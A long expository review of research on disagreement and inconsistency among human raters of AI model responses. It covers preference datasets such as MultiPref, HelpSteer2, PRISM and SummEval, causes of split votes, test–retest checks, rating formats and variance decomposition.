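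Raters can disagree even on factual criteria. They can check a summary against the post it summarises, but they may not know enough to judge a claim about surgery, or specialists may disagree about it. In a study of chatbots' answers to spinal surgery patients, raters were less reliable on accuracy than on overall quality, though this could be partly because most of the answers were about equally accurate.

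### Does agreement fall as models improve?

If raters agree less often about responses of similar quality, there is a good argument that agreement should fall as models improve. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so more comparisons are between two decent responses.

But the argument depends on the models' responses becoming alike, not just their win rates. If one model is much better at poetry and another is much better at spreadsheets, each could win half of all comparisons while raters agreed about almost every one.

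There is fairly strong evidence that raters agree less when two responses are close in quality, since the finding comes from several projects and has a simple explanation. The evidence that agreement has declined over time is weak. Agreement on pairwise comparisons was about 73% in 2020 and between 73% and 77% in 2022, but the tasks, raters and models had all changed. In UPHELD, raters agreed most on the easy cases, which were replies chosen at random and rephrased versions of the writer's own reply. Subasic and colleagues found similar agreement across the other models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. That counts against a general decline, but their raters compared each model with a human writer, so the study can't show how often raters agree when comparing two strong models.

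A direct test would give the same raters the same prompts, with pairs of responses from successive generations of models, and report agreement corrected for chance, but none of these studies did that.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on their pass/fail judgements to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced raters and giving them more time. Agents have since become much better at these projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a top pass rate of 16%, up from the original 2.5% eight months earlier, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scale Labs, which hosts one of the index's leaderboards, gives the agreement rate in its description of the index as 94.4%, the figure from the original study.

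That rate would probably be lower now even if the raters were as good as before. Suppose each rater wrongly passes 2.5% of bad work and wrongly rejects 30% of good work, independently of the others. If 2% of the work is good, two raters agree 94.4% of the time and the majority passes 1.75% of projects, which matches the original results. With the same error rates, agreement would fall to about 88% when the majority passes 16% of projects, and to 76% when it passes 41.3%. Other error rates could fit the original results, but agreement would still fall as the share of good work rose if raters were worse at recognising good work than bad.

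## Why do different raters disagree?

Two raters may choose different responses because one of them made a mistake or because they wanted different things. The agreement rate is the same either way, so researchers have to read the responses to find out which explanation is more likely.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreement in two collections of comparisons. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the response a rater scored higher as the one that rater preferred. Raters preferred opposite responses, with at least one having more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

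The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 of these pairs in each collection. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each collection to check whether they agreed on the causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
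| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The evidence supports this only roughly, because the samples were small and the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also inferred the causes from the text. If one response is much longer than the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split vote, but the raters may have disagreed for another reason.

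### Unclear prompts

Raters who might otherwise agree can choose different responses because they interpret the prompt differently. One prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response, the model introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths. In the other, it displays the program's command line and waits for input. A rater who thinks the user wants a description will choose the first, while one who thinks the user wants to practise database commands will choose the second.

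Hiring more raters would show how many people read the prompt each way, but not what this user meant. If the company knows what the user meant, it can tell the raters. Otherwise, the best response may be to ask the user, though raters can choose that response only if a model has generated it.

### Different readings of the criteria

Raters can also agree on what a prompt means but disagree about what they are supposed to reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If a user writes that they have just failed their driving test for the third time, the first rater might prefer a response about how common this is, the second a sympathetic one, and the third a plan for the next month's lessons.

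Each of these raters could give the same judgements every time, so checking their consistency would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the company should clarify the question before concluding that the raters have different values. If it tells all three that "helpful" means actionable and they then agree, they had originally disagreed about what the word meant.

Some criteria are much easier to apply than others. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well about how much practical advice the reply contained, with a median weighted kappa of 0.77. The kappa was 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Raters can see advice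 directly in the text, but they have to infer understanding.

The format of the question also affects which items raters disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 students on a graduate computer science course to rate the "quality" of responses, deliberately leaving the word undefined. Each student judged the same material twice, once by scoring single responses from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two responses. Two students judged each item. Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons.

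However, the students' largest disagreements mostly fell on different items in the two formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets of items and two unrelated sets of the same sizes would score about 0.11. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items. That may be too strong, because with only two raters per item, a large gap between their scores is partly chance. Some of the largest disagreements would probably have fallen on different items even if the students had repeated the same format.

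### Differences of taste

A user in MultiPref asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and a rater's choice depends mainly on how long an answer they like to read.

In other examples from Zhang and colleagues, raters disagreed about whether a comparison of Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot should use headings or a numbered list, and about how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be. They also disagreed about which of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" was better.

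Raters can share a general preference and still disagree with each other. For example, they may favour longer responses as a group but differ on how long is too long. A company that corrects for the average preference will still have raters whose preferences conflict.

Disagreements about refusals are partly about taste and partly about ethics. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response listed some and the other said there were none. Raters who think the first response could lead to cruelty are making a moral judgement. When both responses refuse, raters may disagree about manner, such as whether the model should lecture the user or just decline. MultiPref contains many more of these cases than HelpSteer2, probably because some of its prompts came from Anthropic's research on harmlessness.

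### Expertise

Raters sometimes disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. A HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and one response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. A mathematician would reject that response, but its confident explanation might impress a rater without the background.

Raters who claim expertise may not be more accurate than those who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for local students of English. The crowdworkers may have misunderstood what kind of expertise the recruitment site was asking about.

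Even experts are less sure of their judgments outside their own specialism. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which they and a language model had judged an answer differently. They deferred to the model more often when the question was only close to their field than when it matched their exact expertise. The comparison used only ten questions of each kind, all chosen because the disagreement was large.

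### The SummEval panels

Experts and crowdworkers can disagree with each other even when the raters within each group agree. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems made from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

Two of the experts had published academic papers on summarization, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. They earned an average of $12 an hour. Both groups received the same instructions.

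One summary described a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. It was accurate but clumsy, and repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, marking it down for inaccuracy although it was accurate. Another summary of the same story was well written and complete. The experts gave it 5.0 on all four qualities, while the crowdworkers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 3.8.

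Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the experts' and crowdworkers' average scores, and used only the experts' scores to test automatic measures. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed the same ratings and found that the crowdworkers had not answered at random. One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four.

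The table gives the range across the four qualities. The last two rows show how much of the variation in a panel's average scores is due to the system that wrote the summary and how much is due to the article. Random scores would give about 1% for systems and 6% for articles.

| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of scoring | Two | One |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.71–0.96 | 0.82–0.83 |
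| Variation between systems | 18–34% | 0.6–1.2% |
| Variation between articles | 5–23% | 11–16% |

The correlation between the crowd's ratings and the experts' ratings was between 0.006 and 0.072. The experts' ratings separated the systems, but the crowd's ratings contained no detectable information about which system was best. A researcher who had only the crowd's ratings might still have trusted them, because their reliability was above 0.8.

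Narayanan tested several explanations. Fabbri and colleagues had suspected that the crowdworkers let an overall impression influence all four scores. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) provides some evidence for this, noting that the crowd's most common score was 4 for every quality, while the experts' varied. But if the crowdworkers had been scoring overall quality, their overall averages should have correlated closely with the experts', and the correlation was only 0.07. The length of the summaries didn't explain the crowd's scores either.

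The crowdworkers must have agreed mostly about individual summaries, in a way unrelated to the experts' judgements. A reliability of 0.82 implies that about 82% of the variation in the crowd's average ratings would reappear with similar raters, but articles and systems together account for at most 17% of the variation. Narayanan's suggestion that the crowdworkers were responding to features of the article that all 16 summaries shared can therefore explain only a small part of their agreement.

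The two panels also followed different procedures. After the first round, the experts could see one another's scores and rechecked those that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. This raised their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41, which was below the crowdworkers' 0.49, to 0.71. The second round helps explain why the experts ended up agreeing, but not why the crowd's scores did not distinguish between the systems.

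A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and average scores would still differ between articles but not between systems. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but measuring agreement among the crowdworkers could not reveal it.

The cause remains unknown. Narayanan warns against treating the result as proof that crowdworkers do poor work, since the panels differed in procedure as well as in membership. The result also comes from a single dataset, and Narayanan audited 13 collections of human ratings and found no other that would allow the same test on individual items.

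### Culture and values

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater were an expert who had read the instructions carefully. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied these in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The sample included groups chosen to match the UK and US populations by age, sex and ethnicity.

Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they thought a language model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and the conversation continued with the highest-scoring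 model. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines about what made a reply good. They collected 8,011 conversations, all in late 2023.

In the survey, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether it should reflect their own values, which averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

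The models' rankings depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a model from Mistral rose seven places among those in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

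Culture is only part of the reason for these shifts. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the rankings of the top ten models changed a lot from one group to the next, so a small regional group could differ from the full sample by chance. Participants also wrote their own prompts. If people in one region ask more about religion, a model that handles religion badly will do worse there even if everyone has the same standards. The researchers reduced this problem by analysing people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, but their questions still differed.

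People also disagreed when they asked the same question. Fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, asked the models whether God exists, or something very close to it, and their preferences still differed. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people who saw the model still preferred another one.

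PRISM probably understates the range of human opinion. All its participants spoke English and did paid work online, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. Some of the differences between raters may also be unstable, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM's raters sometimes contradicted themselves.

### Careless and dishonest work

Some raters use AI to make the judgements they are paid to make themselves. In September 2026 Cox reported that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed contractors for doing this. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of their work. They had found the job joyless and "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

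Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. They may not tell contractors what made them suspicious or use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. A different contractor, who admitted to making random and deliberately bad choices, wanted to sabotage the training.

These accounts, from four anonymous people who were willing to talk to a journalist, show that AI use and sabotage happen, but not how often. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which could mean 1% or 20%. The number of dismissals is also a poor measure, because it leaves out anyone who avoided detection and may include honest people who work quickly or often use dashes.

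For other kinds of online work, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. The share could be lower among raters who only click on the better response, because they have less to gain from a chatbot, but raters who must also write a justification may be more tempted to use one.

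Random choices, sabotage and AI use affect the results differently. Suppose careful raters prefer the new version of a chatbot 60% of the time and agree with one another on 76% of pairs. If one rater in ten clicks at random, the new version's win rate falls to 59% and agreement falls to about 71%. If one in ten instead always picks the response they think is worse, the win rate falls to 58%. Neither changes which version wins here, but both make a real difference harder to detect.

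AI use may be harder to notice because it can raise agreement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster but did make them more confident, and people followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. If three raters all consult the same chatbot, they may agree perfectly because they all submit its answer, and the company will have paid three people without getting an independent human judgment from any of them.

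### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many developers treat disagreement as noise and try to remove it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large set of comparisons for training reward models, three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. If five raters split three to two, the three judgements kept will usually all be on the same side, so a nearly even split looks unanimous.

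Combining judgements makes sense when raters are making mistakes. If each rater independently picks the wrong response 16% of the time, the majority of three raters is wrong about 7% of the time and the majority of five about 3%. Snow and colleagues found in 2008 that the pooled judgements of non-experts could match those of experts on several language tasks, which encouraged researchers to use crowdworkers. A majority vote also limits the damage one saboteur can do. Companies often need a single answer, too, because they have to decide which version of a model to release.

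The calculation assumes that one response is right. Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A majority of five raters will choose the brief answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it about 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the label more predictable, but less likely to reflect the preference of the other 40%. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this objection to specialists, whose disagreements may also reflect different but reasonable standards.

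Reward models can score one response well above another even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict scores on a five-point scale. When raters agreed on the better response, the predicted scores differed by an average of 1.57 points. The average gap was still 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences on both sides, compared with 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favor one side's preference almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed.

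Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI that serves people with different values, want to keep the disagreement in the data. One way is to record the whole distribution of judgements. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both how good a response was and how much opinions of it would vary. These models scored 0.58 to 0.65 on recognising divisive pairs of responses, where guessing gives 0.5, while ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. Despite this improvement, the new models still often failed to tell divisive pairs from the rest.

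Another way is to report results for separate groups, since an overall average may not be enough. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people from the US sample choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were White, average satisfaction across the whole population was slightly higher than when the 100 were representative, but people who were not White were less satisfied.

Reporting results separately for each group of raters is expensive, because each group needs enough raters for a precise result. Separate results can also make a group's members seem to agree when they don't. And a company that offers everyone the same model still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

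Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, object to asking raters to pick a single winner. In their example, a rater could accept either 1957 or 1963 as the year of Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on local subjects. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. A majority accepted at least two responses for 79% of prompts, so choosing one winner would have discarded at least one acceptable response.

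That figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses (65%). If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable when they are allowed to say so, and their written reasons for accepting the discarded responses were often sensible. But two acceptable responses may not be equally good, so a company that wants to know which one people prefer still has to ask them.

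Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection to preserving every judgement. Some raters have no preference and answer only because the form requires it, for instance when scoring a routine greeting, and others have misread the question. If a company records these answers and random clicks as perspectives, it may train its model to respect opinions that nobody holds.

Neither taking a majority vote nor representing both sides works for every kind of disagreement. If raters disagree about whether water expands when it freezes, the company should find out who is right rather than train a chatbot to represent both views. If they disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be, a majority vote discards useful information, such as a reason to let users choose the length. These cases are hard to tell apart with a small panel, because a two-to-one vote could come from a question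 that divides people evenly or from one careless rater.

For this reason, the most useful thing a company can do is keep each rater's judgements, linked by an anonymous code, because it can't recover individual votes from a majority label. The earlier public releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contained only combined labels, so Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the datasets' creators still had the individual judgements.

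## Why does the same rater give different answers?

A record of individual judgements shows which raters disagreed, but not whether a rater would give the same answer again. Researchers can check this by showing a rater the same item later, without mentioning that it is a repeat, and comparing the two answers. This is called a test–retest check. Percentage agreement, kappa and the other statistics for comparing two raters can also be used to compare one rater's two sets of answers.

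Showing raters the same comparison twice helps to explain why they disagree with one another. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If each rater had also repeated their own choices only 73% of the time, there would be no reason to think their tastes differed, because equally inconsistent raters with identical preferences would disagree just as often. If they had repeated their own choices 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would have come from lasting differences between them.

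Researchers can't tell from most preference datasets why a rater gives different answers to the same item, because the same rater seldom sees an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that widely used datasets lack the repeated judgements they needed. Companies have little reason to pay for these, since the same money buys a judgement of a new response.

The delay between the two answers also matters. After ten minutes a rater may remember the first answer, and after six months they may have changed their mind or become better at the job. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after a project to measure the effect of practice, and some of the inconsistency in their labels could reflect improvement.

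Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a consistency check that doesn't require raters to judge the same pair twice. Someone who prefers response A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. Raters can't pass by remembering an earlier answer to the same question, but the check is still easy to pass. Only two of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices among three responses are circular, so a rater who clicks at random passes 75% of the time. A rater whose standards change from one month to the next could pass every time.

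### How closely do people repeat themselves?

How often a rater gives different answers depends on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and labelled many of the same phrases again weeks or months later. The two sets of labels matched 99 to 100% of the time. Grammar has strict rules, and the study treats these figures as an upper limit because stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

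Raters were much less consistent in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), where they marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips and later marked some of the descriptions again. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes ranged from 0.19 for a missing name to 0.66 for phrasing that sounded like English. Raters can easily see whether a description names a character, but they have to judge whether it should. They marked only 90 descriptions twice, so the kappa values for individual error types are imprecise.

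In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored Japanese translations from 0 to 100, and some translations appeared twice. When the screen showed one translation at a time, a translator's two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average, while two translators' scores differed by 20.0. Variance depends on squared differences, and 9.7² is about a quarter of 20.0², so roughly a quarter of the variation between translators came from each translator's own inconsistency. With two translations on the screen, these differences were 14.1 and 19.0, which puts the share above half. The true shares may be higher, because translators could revise earlier scores.

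Raters can also disagree with one another while each stays consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were. They agreed poorly on similarity of meaning (alpha of 0.33), but their own scores were highly stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in the opposite order. Much of their disagreement must therefore have come from lasting differences in how they judged similarity.

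### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the international collection of rated conversations, for accidental repeats. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical material. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

That percentage is an imperfect measure of inconsistency because only 65 of the 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same response. In nearly all the others, the response was different, so the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. The researchers don't report how many of the consistent pairs were exact repeats, so readers can't calculate from the paper how often raters contradicted themselves on identical material.

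The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure probably comes from a much larger set in the appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent. PRISM contains only about 8,000 conversations, so most of those pairs are probably different responses to a single prompt, which raters were supposed to score differently.

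The strongest evidence that raters are inconsistent comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person said "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) can be buried.

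PRISM's design may explain some of these cases. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a slider with no visible numbers, and after the opening message they showed two replies from the same model together. A model could answer "thank you" with the same words twice, and the participant might then have scored one reply and left the other slider alone. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which could be an untouched slider if it started in the middle. Checking which turn of the conversation each rating came from would help settle this.

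### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No real opinion | The rater had no preference but had to give a score | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | The rater judged by whatever came to mind at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
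| Measurement fault | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Real preference | The rater had a view that was not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The first two categories come from research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference when they are asked for it. The same rater can find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced when they are thinking about fairness, and evasive when they want a straight answer.

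A company should discard scores that reflect no opinion, ask a clearer question if raters are forming opinions on the spot, and fix the task if raters are misreading it.

The counts are much less reliable than the categories. One person can supply several cases, and three scores for the same greeting make three pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the cases by reading each exchange and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. This method made it likely that routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, would go into "no real opinion", as all 18 did. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% in the largest category does not estimate the share of all ratings that lack an opinion behind them.

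### Wording and harm ratings in PluriHarms

The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three such pairs, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, which one person scored 100 and 0.

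Comparing a rater's scores on prompts meant to be equivalent tests sensitivity to wording rather than memory or mood. The test depends on the prompts being equivalent, which one researcher decided. Participants scored one of the reactor prompts 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researcher considered unimportant.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters judge harm differently. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. According to the main text, removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the researchers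 report that in simulated panels of five, verdicts changed on 17 prompts with only the more consistent raters and on 11 with only the less consistent ones. They don't show there how they reached 18.6%.

The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it compares scores for different prompts. A rater who sensibly gives 5 to a question about medieval swords and 100 to a request for bomb-making instructions has a high ratio, while a rater who gives 100 to every prompt about weapons has a ratio of zero. Raters who find nearly everything harmful will therefore tend to look consistent, which could produce the 13-point gap even if every rater were reliable. A company that removed raters with high ratios might lose the ones who read most carefully.

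### Does it matter if raters contradict themselves?

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that random inconsistency averages out over thousands of ratings. They reply that it won't if inconsistent raters lean in one direction, but their evidence for this is the harm result, which has the problem just described.

A more technical objection is that statistical models can already allow for unreliable raters and difficult items. The researchers answer that a larger error term does not distinguish a rater with no opinion from a rater with two competing opinions, and the two need different remedies. This is a good reason to investigate the cause of an inconsistency but a weaker reason to reject such models, since giving very little weight to scores for greetings has nearly the same effect as discarding them.

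Inattention could also explain much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistency persisted among raters who had passed attention checks and that it varied with content and wording. But even careful raters who passed an earlier check might stop paying attention, especially when they reach a greeting.

The researchers argue that repeats need not cost too much, because a small set of repeated items would be enough. They also argue that safety training and evaluation still depend on people, even if human feedback matters less as developers train on tasks that a computer can check. Their examples show that raters sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. The researchers concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

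### Order, fatigue and drift

A rater's answer can depend on what they have just read. They may find "Great question!" friendly after ten curt responses but irritating after ten gushing ones. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research in which the order of information and the presence of irrelevant alternatives changed people's choices.

An output's position on the screen and the quality of the outputs shown beside it may have only small effects on its rating. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's position made very little difference to its score, and that showing a stronger translation alongside it lowered the score slightly but consistently. Their raters were professionals with detailed descriptions of what each score meant, so these results may not hold for crowdworkers with vaguer instructions.

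There is less evidence on fatigue. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had five people compare every possible pair of eight texts, which took an hour on average. Three of them found it tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed. People who scored the same texts one at a time finished in 26 minutes. Skimming probably makes judgements less consistent, but the study did not measure whether later answers were worse than earlier ones.

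Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standards. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently the second time in all three myths. The sequence of labels was much the same but started one step earlier or later. The study had only one reader and an unusual task, but it shows that someone can be consistent in one part of a judgement and inconsistent in another.

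*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) may also show drift. Kappa was 0.98 when different people labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. People who work weeks apart may have come to apply different standards. But the close agreement within a minute could also mean that the raters were working together, and the longest gaps came in later batches, when academic pressure was delaying the work.

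People's general views seem to last longer than their individual scores. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of PRISM's participants back after two years and showed them their old statements about how an AI model should behave. Most now used AI far more often, but 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with an old statement is easier than producing it again, and 47% chose to edit theirs.

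### The effect of the rating format

A rater may score response A above response B and still choose B when asked which is better. Psychologists have known about such reversals since experiments with gambles in 1971. Raters tend to check a response against a standard when they score it, but to focus on how two responses differ when they compare them.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses. Some raters scored each response from 1 to 7, and others chose the better response or called the pair equal. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables show the reverse.)

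In this result, 13 people did the scoring and another 13 did the comparisons, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between raters rather than people contradicting themselves. Most of the conflict involved ties. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs, and when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Whether raters scored or compared responses affected the conclusions. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on scores and one on comparisons, to select a language model's best responses, then measured how much each improved its win rate against a reference model. When raters compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons did clearly better, with a gain of 11.2 percentage points against 5.3 for the one trained on scores. When raters scored responses, the gains were almost the same, at 4.3 points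 for the reward model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

*PRISM-X* provides a better test of self-contradiction, because the same people used both formats. Kirk and colleagues had each participant talk to four models, rate every conversation from 0 to 100, and rank the models. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order, counting each tie as half a match. Participants gave both in the same session, about the same conversations, so changing tastes can't explain the mismatches. The models' average ratings were within about ten points of each other, which made contradictions more likely.

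Across all participants, though, ratings, rankings and the amounts people said they would pay for each model all put the four models in the same order. This supports the argument that much individual inconsistency averages out in comparisons between models. The inconsistency is more of a problem for a company that wants to tailor a model to each user.

Popp and colleagues tried four rating formats and also collected spoken and written comments. GPT-4 came first in all four formats, but the order of the other models varied. A different group of five people used each format, so differences between the groups could explain why the order varied.

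### Separating raters from sessions

To make scores more consistent, a company needs to know where the variation comes from. Generalizability theory, developed by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues, extends the intraclass correlation to more sources of variation, such as the session in which a rating took place:

V_total = V_item + V_rater + V_session + V_residual

V_item covers differences between responses, and V_rater covers lasting differences between raters, in both taste and strictness. V_session covers anything that shifts all the raters' scores on the same day, such as new instructions. V_residual covers the rest, such as the effect of one rater's bad mood.

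To estimate these variances, several raters have to score the same responses in more than one session. The average squared difference between two scores for a response should be:

- 2(V_session + V_residual) for the same rater in different sessions
- 2(V_rater + V_residual) for different raters in the same session
- 2(V_rater + V_session + V_residual) for different raters in different sessions

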